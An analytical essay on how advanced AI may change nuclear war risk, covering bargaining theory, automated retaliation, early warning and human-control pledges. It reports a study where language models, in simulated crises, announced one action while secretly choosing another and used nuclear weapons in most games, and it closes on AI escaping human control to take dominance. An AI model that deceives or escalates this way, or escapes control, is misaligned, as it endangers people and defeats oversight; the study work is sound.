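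Missiles and space rockets are a historical example of how policy can separate two uses of one technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although the governments had made these choices for other reasons.

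AI companies might cooperate because governments are valuable customers. American chemical manufacturers accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Similar commercial pressure is a plausible reason for AI companies to follow common standards, but it does not solve the problem of secret government projects. Watermarks can identify military systems, but a system without one could still be military.

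Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating gave a country no more than a small, brief advantage and reaching AGI first did not let it eliminate its rivals. They expect the major powers to reach important advances at nearly the same time, which would help to meet these conditions. The conditions would not hold if one country had a fast takeoff. The cartel is therefore most plausible among several AI powers of similar strength, which would probably still have nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

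## Nuclear risk among several states with advanced AI

If no state gains a decisive lead and no treaty eliminates nuclear weapons, several nuclear powers will continue to coexist, some or all of them with advanced AI. The annual risk of nuclear war then depends on how often they have disputes and on what turns a dispute into a war. Political scientists usually analyse this with the bargaining theory of war, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

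### Why states fight when war is costly

Fearon starts from a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B. A does better by fighting only if its share of a settlement is below p − c_A, and B does better by fighting only if A's share is above p + c_B. Both prefer any settlement between these limits:

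p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war against state B, and war would do each side damage equal to 20% of the prize's value, both should prefer any deal that gives A between 40% and 80% of the prize. Greater damage widens this range. If war would do each side more damage than the whole prize is worth, as a large nuclear exchange surely would, any division is better for both than war.

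Rational states can still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which is the commitment problem. Or the prize may be impossible to divide, so no compromise is available.

Nuclear weapons do not remove these obstacles, because a leader in a crisis usually chooses how much risk to run rather than choosing between peace and certain annihilation. If a state's losses in a nuclear war would be 20 times the value of the prize, a confrontation with a 1% chance of causing one has an expected loss of only a fifth of the prize's value. Smaller weapons can make that loss look lower still. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars.

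Fearon's theory assumes that leaders calculate sensibly, which they often don't. Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, puts much of the blame for major wars on clever leaders who had fairly good information and still decided badly, and he doubts that AI will solve this problem. The theory is therefore most useful for finding the conditions in which even careful leaders might fight.

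### Secrets and bluffs

Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not, and it has good reason to exaggerate both. Let P_A and P_B be the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning. A settlement exists only if:

P_A + P_B − 1 < c_A + c_B

If each side gives itself a 70% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 140%, which exceeds 100% by 40 points. No deal will then satisfy both sides unless they expect their combined losses from war to exceed 40% of the value of what they are disputing.

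AI will probably make these estimates less reliable at first. AI capabilities are harder to observe than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of them are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could study the same pair of AI programmes and each conclude that its own was ahead.

Hidden access to an enemy's networks is especially hard to reveal, because revealing it destroys the advantage. Suppose A and B would have equal chances in a war, and fighting would lose each of them the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize. Without B knowing, A plants malware that raises its own chance to 80%. A will now accept no less than 0.7 of the prize, while B still thinks the odds are even and will concede no more than 0.6. A could prove its strength by disclosing the malware, but B would then remove it. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state in B's position could enter a confrontation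 without knowing that an attacker had already compromised its systems.

In his chapter on AI, Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same technology. If each side suspects the other is inside its networks, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which he thinks could be a mild force for peace. But this depends on both sides being vulnerable. A state that could clear every intruder out of its own systems while disabling its enemy's would gain a large advantage, at least briefly.

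Once governments have had advanced AI for some years, better forecasts could bring their estimates closer together, as Kreps hopes. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might be less prone to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human judgement. However, AI would help more with predicting strength than resolve. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors affect them and there are so few past cases. AI could also increase confusion by making deception and propaganda easier, including for third parties that might benefit from a war between two rivals.

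### A power shift in two periods

Commitment problems are more worrying, because they can arise even when states agree about all the facts. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war today would settle who owns it in both. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6 but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.1. Either war would reduce its payoff by c.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 2 − c, or 1.2 − c. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will have no reason to leave it more than it could win by fighting, which is 0.1 − c, or nothing if c is above 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most:

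1 + max(0, 0.1 − c)

The declining state does better by fighting whenever c is below 0.2.

A deal could leave both states better off than war. If c is 0.1, war is worth 1.1 to the declining state. The rising state could offer it the whole prize today and 0.15 of the prize tomorrow, for a total of 1.15. The rising state would keep 0.85, which is more than the 0.8, minus its own costs, that it could expect from war. But it would have no reason to hand over the 0.15 when tomorrow came, and the declining state knows this.

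The table changes the numbers. In the last row, the shift still happens after the first period, but the prize lasts for ten.

| Chance of winning today | Chance of winning tomorrow | Periods the prize lasts | The declining state fights if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | It never fights |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |

In this example, a smaller decline causes no risk of war, because the rising state can offer enough today to make up for the loss. A longer future has the opposite effect. Leaders who think AI would make their defeat permanent are closer to the last row than to the first, and will accept much greater losses to avoid it.

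The threat of nuclear retaliation prevents these wars by keeping c high. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 10 on the declining state. In the first row, that state would attack only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 2%, but in the last row the threshold rises to 50%. It might think the chance was below 50% if AI had made the rising state's arsenal look vulnerable.

A declining state has less to fear from falling behind if it will still be able to retaliate with its own nuclear arsenal. Rapid power shifts are therefore most dangerous where AI has weakened deterrence on both sides, because the declining state may then think it could win a war now but would be helpless later.

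AI could make large shifts in power between states much more common. If two economies start out equal and one grows 5% a year while the other grows 2%, the first takes about 24 years to become twice the size of the second. If the first doubled every year and the second every eighteen months, it would take three years. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war. A rival's growth matters to a nuclear state mainly when it pays for weapons that threaten that state's ability to retaliate.

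Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a likely cause of war. The first reason for restraint will disappear after transformative AI arrives, because nobody will be able to dismiss it as science fiction.

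In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They consider it particularly plausible when a rival will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They add that the risks they describe could materialise long after someone builds AGI. In the two-period example, the danger returns whenever a new technology threatens to cause another large shift.

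### What leaders believe about AI

The declining state's decision depends on the odds its leaders expect, which may be wrong. Suppose its real chance of winning tomorrow is 0.3, as in the second row of the table, but its leaders think it is 0.1. If war would do them damage worth 0.15, they will start a war that the real odds gave them no reason to fight.

Mueller thinks beliefs about AGI's effects matter more for stability than the effects themselves. For AI to cause a war, Mueller argues, leaders must first become more interested in using force, perhaps because they feel insecure or invincible, and then deterrence must fail. Writers on AI usually concentrate on the first condition. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI than in other disputes, unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

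Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and he expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. If he is right, nobody will be sure for a long time what AGI can do for a military. He advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. He concedes that governments have limited influence over such claims, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to promise as much as possible.

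Wrong beliefs can also prevent war. A government that underestimates AI will not start a preventive war over it, and one that wrongly thinks an enemy's missiles would survive an attack will not attack them. But these errors are unreliable protection because a single impressive demonstration could suddenly correct them.

Mueller notes that a state with AGI might itself launch preventive attacks on its competitors to preserve its advantage. To discourage attacks on its AI, a state can protect its data centres, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. These strategies partly conflict, because a state's vulnerability to attack might reassure its rivals, and better protection removes that vulnerability. Threatening to hit a rival's AI in return may not deter a state that is far behind, since it might gladly lose its own AI in exchange for destroying a more advanced one.

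### Abundance and stakes that cannot be shared

In his 1995 article, Fearon considered indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue. Advanced AI should make compensation easier. If automated industry made every country many times richer, a government could offer far more for a disputed island or fishing ground than it can today.

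Abundance could also reduce the number of disputes. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and that growth might ease tensions and encourage liberalisation. Suppose a country's income rises tenfold while the value of a disputed gas field stays the same. Peace becomes more attractive, both because the field falls from 5% to 0.5% of the country's yearly income and because a nuclear war would destroy much more wealth.

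Nuclear powers seldom confront each other over things they could simply buy. The disputes over Berlin, Kashmir and Taiwan became dangerous because of sovereignty, security and national pride. Also, only one country can be the strongest in its region, however rich they all become. Wealth from advanced AI would let governments afford larger arsenals, and new industries would give them new things to claim. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical accidental war that begins when the United States demands a larger share of the Moon's surface.

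A dispute over space resources would probably be more a problem of commitment than of indivisibility. Two countries could divide the Moon between them, but the division might not last if one could build factories on its half faster. Abundance therefore helps most to keep the peace once growth has slowed and everyone has become rich. It may do little while growth is fastest and shares of the new wealth are still unsettled.

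### Leaders with less to lose

Deterrence also assumes that retaliation would destroy something the attacker values. A commenter on the same essay argued that an AI system might have much less to lose if it could be restored from backups. In the extreme case, it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition.

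One reply is that the lead needed to justify a strike depends on what the attacker cares about. An actor that can rebuild easily, tolerates risk and cares mainly about the distant future needs only a fairly small lead, while a government that cares about its people needs to be so far ahead that it could win with almost no losses. Automation could make a government more like the first kind of attacker by reducing its practical need for civilians.

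Breaking the harm from retaliation into parts shows how much of it depends on the leader. All the numbers in the table are invented and use the same units as the two-period example.

| Cost of retaliation to the leader | Leader who values the population | Leader who mostly does not |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 | 1 |
| Lost production before automation | 4 | 4 |
| Danger to the regime before automation | 1 | 1 |
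| Total before automation | 11 | 6 |
| Total if automation cuts lost production to 0.5 and danger to the regime to 0.2 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

In the ten-period version of the example, the declining state fights if the expected loss is below 5. Certain retaliation deters both leaders before automation, but only the first leader afterwards. Automation removes a practical reason for caution that used to restrain even leaders who cared little about their people, though it does not on its own make leaders indifferent to nuclear war.

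Automation would probably reduce a leader's losses from nuclear war by less than this argument suggests. A backup preserves software but not the chips, power stations and factories it needs, and large data centres are easy targets. Enemies could also target whatever the leader still valued, including bunkers and AI facilities. Rulers have families, and most depend on officers and officials who would lose theirs. The argument is therefore strongest for a dictator with a highly automated army and economy, or for an AI system that has escaped human control. It is weak for an elected government, which would be getting its own voters killed.

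The essay is less concerned with a leader who deliberately starts a nuclear war than with one who becomes more willing to seize resources or negotiate through threats. This seems right. A leader who comes to fear nuclear war half as much will accept twice the risk of it for the same gain, and many small increases in risk could produce a war that nobody wanted.

### Bargaining between AI-guided states

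If governments rely on AI to advise them or negotiate for them, how well they bargain will depend partly on how those systems interact. Jesse Clifton uses the bargaining theory of war in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to argue that very capable systems could still fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. This is because greater intelligence does not by itself reveal what the other side is hiding or make a promise credible.

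AI systems might be able to prove their commitments to each other in a way human diplomats cannot. If two programs can inspect each other's code, each can contain a rule to cooperate only if the other will too, so cooperation doesn't depend on trust. But the same openness makes threats credible. One system could bind itself to a harsh demand first, leaving the other side to give in or fight.

Disagreements about fairness can also prevent a deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, trained AI agents on games with several good outcomes, each of which favoured a different player. The usual methods for teaching agents to cooperate failed when the agents had learned different standards for choosing among those outcomes. Agents that could adapt to more than one standard cooperated much more often, but an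 agent that is more willing to accept another's standard is also easier to exploit.

Nuclear negotiators could easily have the same trouble. If the United States and China halved their usable stockpiles, they would have 1,850 and 310 warheads. An American system might treat equal percentages as fair, while a Chinese one might insist on equal numbers, and each might treat the other's offer as an attempt to cheat. The experiments used very simple games, and governments would have more time to notice what they were disagreeing about. They could also tell their systems to accept a less favourable standard if the alternative was war.

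An AI mediator might even help with hidden malware. Both sides could give their secrets to a program they trusted, which would work out a settlement without disclosing them. In the earlier example, it might award A 75% of the prize. B would then suspect that A had a hidden advantage, and might reject the settlement and start searching its networks. So both sides would have to bind themselves to the settlement before seeing it, which is hard to imagine in a dispute over anything vital.

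### When rivals can copy each other

The spread of AI from the leader to its rivals could reduce all of these dangers, since a state that expects to catch up has less reason to fight. Mueller suggests China might be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then using it better than the Americans do. China would spy on American laboratories, but attacking them would be counterproductive because it would be relying on their research. Miles Brundage, in a separate chapter, says leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power.

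Weak security can reduce the danger of preventive war, because the motive for such a war disappears if espionage keeps every lead small enough. In the two-period example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 can cause a war, but a fall to 0.3 cannot. Weak security is still usually a reason to worry about AI, and Brundage worries that thieves would use what they stole recklessly.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, also expects leads to be short, because rivals will soon copy or counter every technical advantage, but he is much more pessimistic about the consequences. He thinks competition will become less predictable, because nobody knows at first how well a new technology will perform, and states have to keep changing direction. He predicts that the next 15 years will be more dangerous whatever policies particular governments choose.

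Either view can be right, depending on how large each shift is. One big shift with a 10% chance of causing a war is less dangerous than ten smaller ones with a 2% chance each, which together carry about an 18% chance. Ten shifts too small to give anyone a reason to fight add no risk. Bracken's argument is therefore strongest where a new technology surprises rivals and is effective before they can copy it.

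Short leads could also make restraint easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to be realistic, but the numbers can illustrate what happens when the states play repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back until the other races. Racing then gains a state one point now and loses it one point in every later round, so restraint is at least as good if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. A state that expected to win outright would not care about later rounds. If rivals quickly copy each other's advances, no state can expect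 to win outright, and arms control becomes more plausible.

Fearon guesses that advanced AI would also favour the defender in conventional war if several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would help defenders hit them. Defenders could also control smarter mines. This advantage would make a settlement easier to reach. Suppose either side would have only a 30% chance of winning if it attacked. Even if war caused no losses, both would prefer an even split of the prize to attacking. If the attacker had a 70% chance instead, each would want to go first, and no settlement would satisfy both unless their combined losses from war were at least 40% of the prize's value.

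Stronger defence should lower nuclear risk, because fewer successful invasions would mean fewer desperate governments with nuclear weapons. The danger comes before every state has the technology. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that early users of AI might seize other disputed territory. He mentions a possible Chinese attack that would use better targeting to disable American forces near Taiwan. The United States could protect its conventional missiles there by moving and hiding them, as nuclear powers do with their nuclear missiles, but only if it acts in time.

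Proxy wars could become more common even if nuclear deterrence holds. Goldstein and Salib think an AGI superpower might start such wars with impunity, which would greatly increase warfare worldwide without necessarily making all-out nuclear war much more likely. The limited effect on nuclear war depends on the superpower avoiding countries with intact nuclear arsenals. Each proxy war would also carry some risk of nuclear escalation. If there were five times as many, each would have to be one-fifth as likely to escalate for the total risk to stay the same.

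### More nuclear states and unequal AI

Most of these reasons for optimism apply to rivals with similar technology. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs. If four of the nine had advanced AI, six pairs would be between states with it, ten would be between states without it, and 20 would be unequal, with advanced AI on only one side. Three new nuclear states without advanced AI would raise the number of unequal pairs to 32. Most pairs of countries have nothing to fight over, but power could shift fastest in the unequal pairs, and the weaker side in those pairs would find it hardest to protect its arsenal.

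Bracken has a world close to this one in mind. He attributes the coming danger to new military technologies, the return of nuclear weapons to strategic competition (including among second- and third-tier countries), and large shifts in international power as advanced technology spreads. In his view, the classic dangers of the Cold War are well understood, but states will have to discover the new ones as they go.

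Bracken's main example is the use of AI to track mobile targets. American car insurers offer discounts to customers who install a phone app, whose data shows how fast someone accelerates and whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken argues that AI can similarly combine phone data, hacking, drones and satellites to follow military targets, including leaders and many missiles. The comparison works well for truck crews and officials who carry phones, particularly in a poor country that depends on foreign networks. It is much less persuasive for submarines, which Bracken also lists, because a submerged crew is not sending data to anyone. A small nuclear power with only trucks and aircraft therefore has more to fear from such tracking than one with a few quiet submarines.

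Allies could reduce the inequality by sharing AI, but this could also shift the military balance suddenly. If China gave Pakistan advanced targeting software, for example, India might see Pakistan's forces change as much in a few weeks as they otherwise would have in decades. The United States could respond by helping India, which might restore the balance or alarm China. A patron willing to risk the alliance could also use its control over the software to restrain its ally.

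The overall risk could rise even if relations between the strongest powers improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six pairs of nuclear states are dangerous. Three pairs are between AI powers, and three are between states with unequal technology. Each pair adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war, for a total of 0.3%. If shared technology halves the risk in the first three pairs but unequal technology triples it in the others, the total rises to about 0.53%, even though the risk between the United States and China has halved.

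## Nuclear decisions made or advised by AI

How governments decide to launch nuclear weapons also affects whether a dispute becomes a nuclear war. A leader who is warned of a nuclear attack relies on sensors, officers and advisers. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and it could also carry out the launch.

### From a warning to a launch

A nuclear decision usually starts when satellites or radars detect what may be incoming missiles. Officers assess whether the attack is real and where it came from. Advisers describe the possible responses, the leader authorises one, and crews launch the weapons. AI could be used at any of these steps.

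| Step | What AI could improve | What it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sort sensor readings faster and more accurately | Report an attack that is not happening |
| Assessment | Compare the warning with other intelligence | Accept fake images or planted data |
| Advice | Find more options and predict how the enemy would respond | Repeat human biases or hide good options |
| Authorisation | Keep the leader in contact with the forces | Leave the leader approving a conclusion nobody can check |
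| Launch | Ensure retaliation if the leaders are dead | Start a war by mistake |

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because the system showed so few missiles and ground radars had not seen any, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. A modern AI system could also compare satellite and radar readings, but it might fail in ways its developers had not foreseen, because there is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds that faster data processing is less useful against an enemy with a small arsenal, because a small arsenal produces less data.

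Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, and the system always detects one but also raises a false alarm once every ten years. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, an alarm in quiet times would still be only about 9% likely to be real. In a crisis that raises the chance of attack to 5% a year, the same alarm would be 83% likely to be real. Officers should therefore treat it very differently in a crisis than in quiet times.

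Officers may find it harder to catch false alarms as an AI warning system improves, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Suppose officers used to dismiss nine out of ten false alarms. If AI makes false alarms a tenth as common but officers stop questioning them, just as many will reach the leader as before.

An enemy or a third party can also distort an assessment by supplying false evidence. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher warned in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake (a convincing fake video, image or recording) could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Dumbacher wants people to keep control of early warning as well as the launch decision. This is sensible, because a leader who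 controls the launch decision can still start a war if the warning is false.

Having less time to check an AI assessment would also make it more influential. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional decision window at 15 to 30 minutes and says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer, could cut it to less than ten. A country whose satellites could see the rocket launch would lose less time, although it might not know the target until much later.

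### Why a state might automate retaliation

A government that fears a disarming strike has to worry about losing its leaders as well as its missiles. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, for this reason. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, though with very little information.

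A system like Perimeter could make leaders less likely to launch on a doubtful warning, because they know that their country will retaliate even if they die. Requiring both an explosion and a lost connection also protects against a single faulty sensor, but a terrorist bomb in the capital could meet both conditions.

Automated nuclear retaliation appeals more to countries that are more vulnerable to a disarming strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state believes it faces a 0.5% annual chance of such a strike and expects automated retaliation to cut it to 0.1%. It would consider automation worthwhile if it added less than 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk of accidental launch. A state with secure submarines might face only a 0.02% chance of a disarming strike, so it would gain almost nothing. If AI makes arsenals look easier to find and destroy, more governments will be in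 the first state's position. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend stronger second-strike forces to make automation less tempting.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter attacks on Washington. Advocates of such a system usually say that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons leave too little time for people to respond.

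AI Frontiers argues that no government will delegate the launch decision, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement and authoritarian ones especially dislike giving up power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about current plans, although published requests might not include secret projects. It is weaker evidence about what a frightened government would do. Soviet leaders also guarded their authority closely, but they still built Perimeter to allow retaliation if they were killed.

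Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states may also have the least reliable AI and the least money for testing it.

### Automated threats

A state could also automate its weapons to win a dispute. Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have a similar effect, because an opponent is more likely to believe a suicidal threat if no leader has to choose to carry it out.

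Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Putin decides whether to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows how automation changed the answers.

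| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking Russian forces anyway | Lower | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

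The first survey stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The second and third omitted that sentence, which made the automated and ordinary versions of the threat more alike. In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary one.

The most surprising result is that members of parliament became less willing to fight even though they didn't think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

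Survey respondents were all told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would find the threat much harder to confirm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that states would not share the source code and would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation could tempt a reckless government, but not that automation would reliably win a crisis.

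If an automated launch system worked, rivals might copy it. If two rivals each had a system with a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 2%. The other side's system could then respond before anyone had time to explain the error.

### Language models in simulated crises

Even if people keep control of nuclear launches, they may ask AI what to do. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

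One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while the other had 347 warheads and a larger army. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the one they announced. They chose from a list of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

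At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne counted anything from a single tactical strike on a military target upwards, and all-out nuclear war was much rarer. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic attack | Games with all-out nuclear war |
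|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, which could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

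The game encouraged escalation in other ways. Threats to attack cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the game rewarded nuclear use. Victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they read that backing down would make allies defect. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

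The sample is also small. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. No humans played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

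The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 played very differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won 75% of them. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But a government could test an AI adviser in slow exercises, find it cautious, and then get very different advice when missiles seemed to be half an hour away.

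AI Frontiers objects that studies like this one leave out the politics that would keep AI away from the decision. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models decide on nuclear use, and he expects newer versions to replace the models he tested soon. His results are therefore weak evidence about any systems that governments deploy, which would have different instructions, data and human supervision, and even weaker evidence about AI after a transformation of the economy. More capable systems could be better at finding peaceful settlements, or better at winning through threats. The experiment shows that developers cannot assume models will show restraint, a more limited conclusion than the 95% figure suggests.

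### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said in separate statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described this as an informal understanding and called for a legally binding agreement that would include more nuclear powers.

The United States promised in its 2022 National Defense Strategy to keep a human "in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. Section 1638 of its defence law for the 2025 financial year supports this principle. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has not, which is a serious gap given its history with Perimeter.

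Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are useful mainly because they make open automation more embarrassing. They would be very hard to verify, since a country could change the software after an inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that signatories write the ban into their domestic law, and that states threaten sanctions against anyone they catch building an automated system. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found their joint statement easy to agree on because neither would have considered delegating the decision anyway. If so, the statement may do little to restrain a leader who does want to delegate it.

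A promise about the final decision also does not restrict the use of AI in earlier steps. A president who has six minutes to approve an attack, based on an AI assessment that no adviser has had time to check, is still formally in control. The gap between formal and actual control will grow if AI becomes better than people at assessing warnings, because overruling it will look increasingly reckless. But human control would matter most in the rare cases when the AI is wrong.

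### Human weaknesses that AI could amplify

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, is more immediately worried about the people in control. His 2020 chapter with the security scholar Herbert Lin, *The caveman and the bomb in the digital age*, considers human psychology, nuclear weapons and digital technology together. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Slovic warns that AI deceptions and "the deceptions of our own minds" may make nuclear wars inevitable unless countries eliminate the weapons. He sees reducing the chance of nuclear use now as a step towards abolition.

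One weakness Slovic studies is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. A plan that kills two million people may feel hardly worse than one that kills one million. Another is the prominence effect, in which a person facing a difficult choice follows the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as national security, and neglects the others. Suppose an AI adviser offers one plan that destroys 90% of an enemy's missiles and kills two million people, and another that destroys 80% and kills 200,000. If it lists the plans by military success, it will encourage the leader to focus on the missiles and neglect the deaths.

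*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) adds three more biases that can affect leaders: overconfidence, underestimating how long their plans will take, and trusting a judgement because it fits a convincing story. McDermott thinks these biases matter most in newer nuclear states where one person holds most of the power and few institutions can object. She also argues that AI often magnifies human biases because it learns from material that people supply.

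AI could correct some of these mistakes too. It could present deaths as prominently as destroyed missiles, or argue against the leader's first idea. Such disagreement would help in a crisis because people under pressure tend to settle on the first proposals they hear. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up early, and officials had time to reject them. But leaders might not want an adviser that disagrees with them.

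Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a workshop that studied both kinds of bias together. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and input from AI. This is a promising way to study how people and machines influence each other's mistakes, although a workshop cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack.

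There is a strong case that human weakness is the nearer danger, because it could lead to nuclear war even if no government automates a launch, and fake videos and faulty AI analysis already exist. This argument applies less reliably after transformative AI arrives, when people may do much less of the analysis themselves. Their biases might then matter less than whether the AI is pursuing the goals they gave it.

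### If humans lose control of AI

Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race to build superintelligence, humanity could lose control of it altogether. The AI could then take the dominant position that the competing states had wanted. No such system has existed, so predictions about how it would treat nuclear weapons have to rely on general arguments about incentives.

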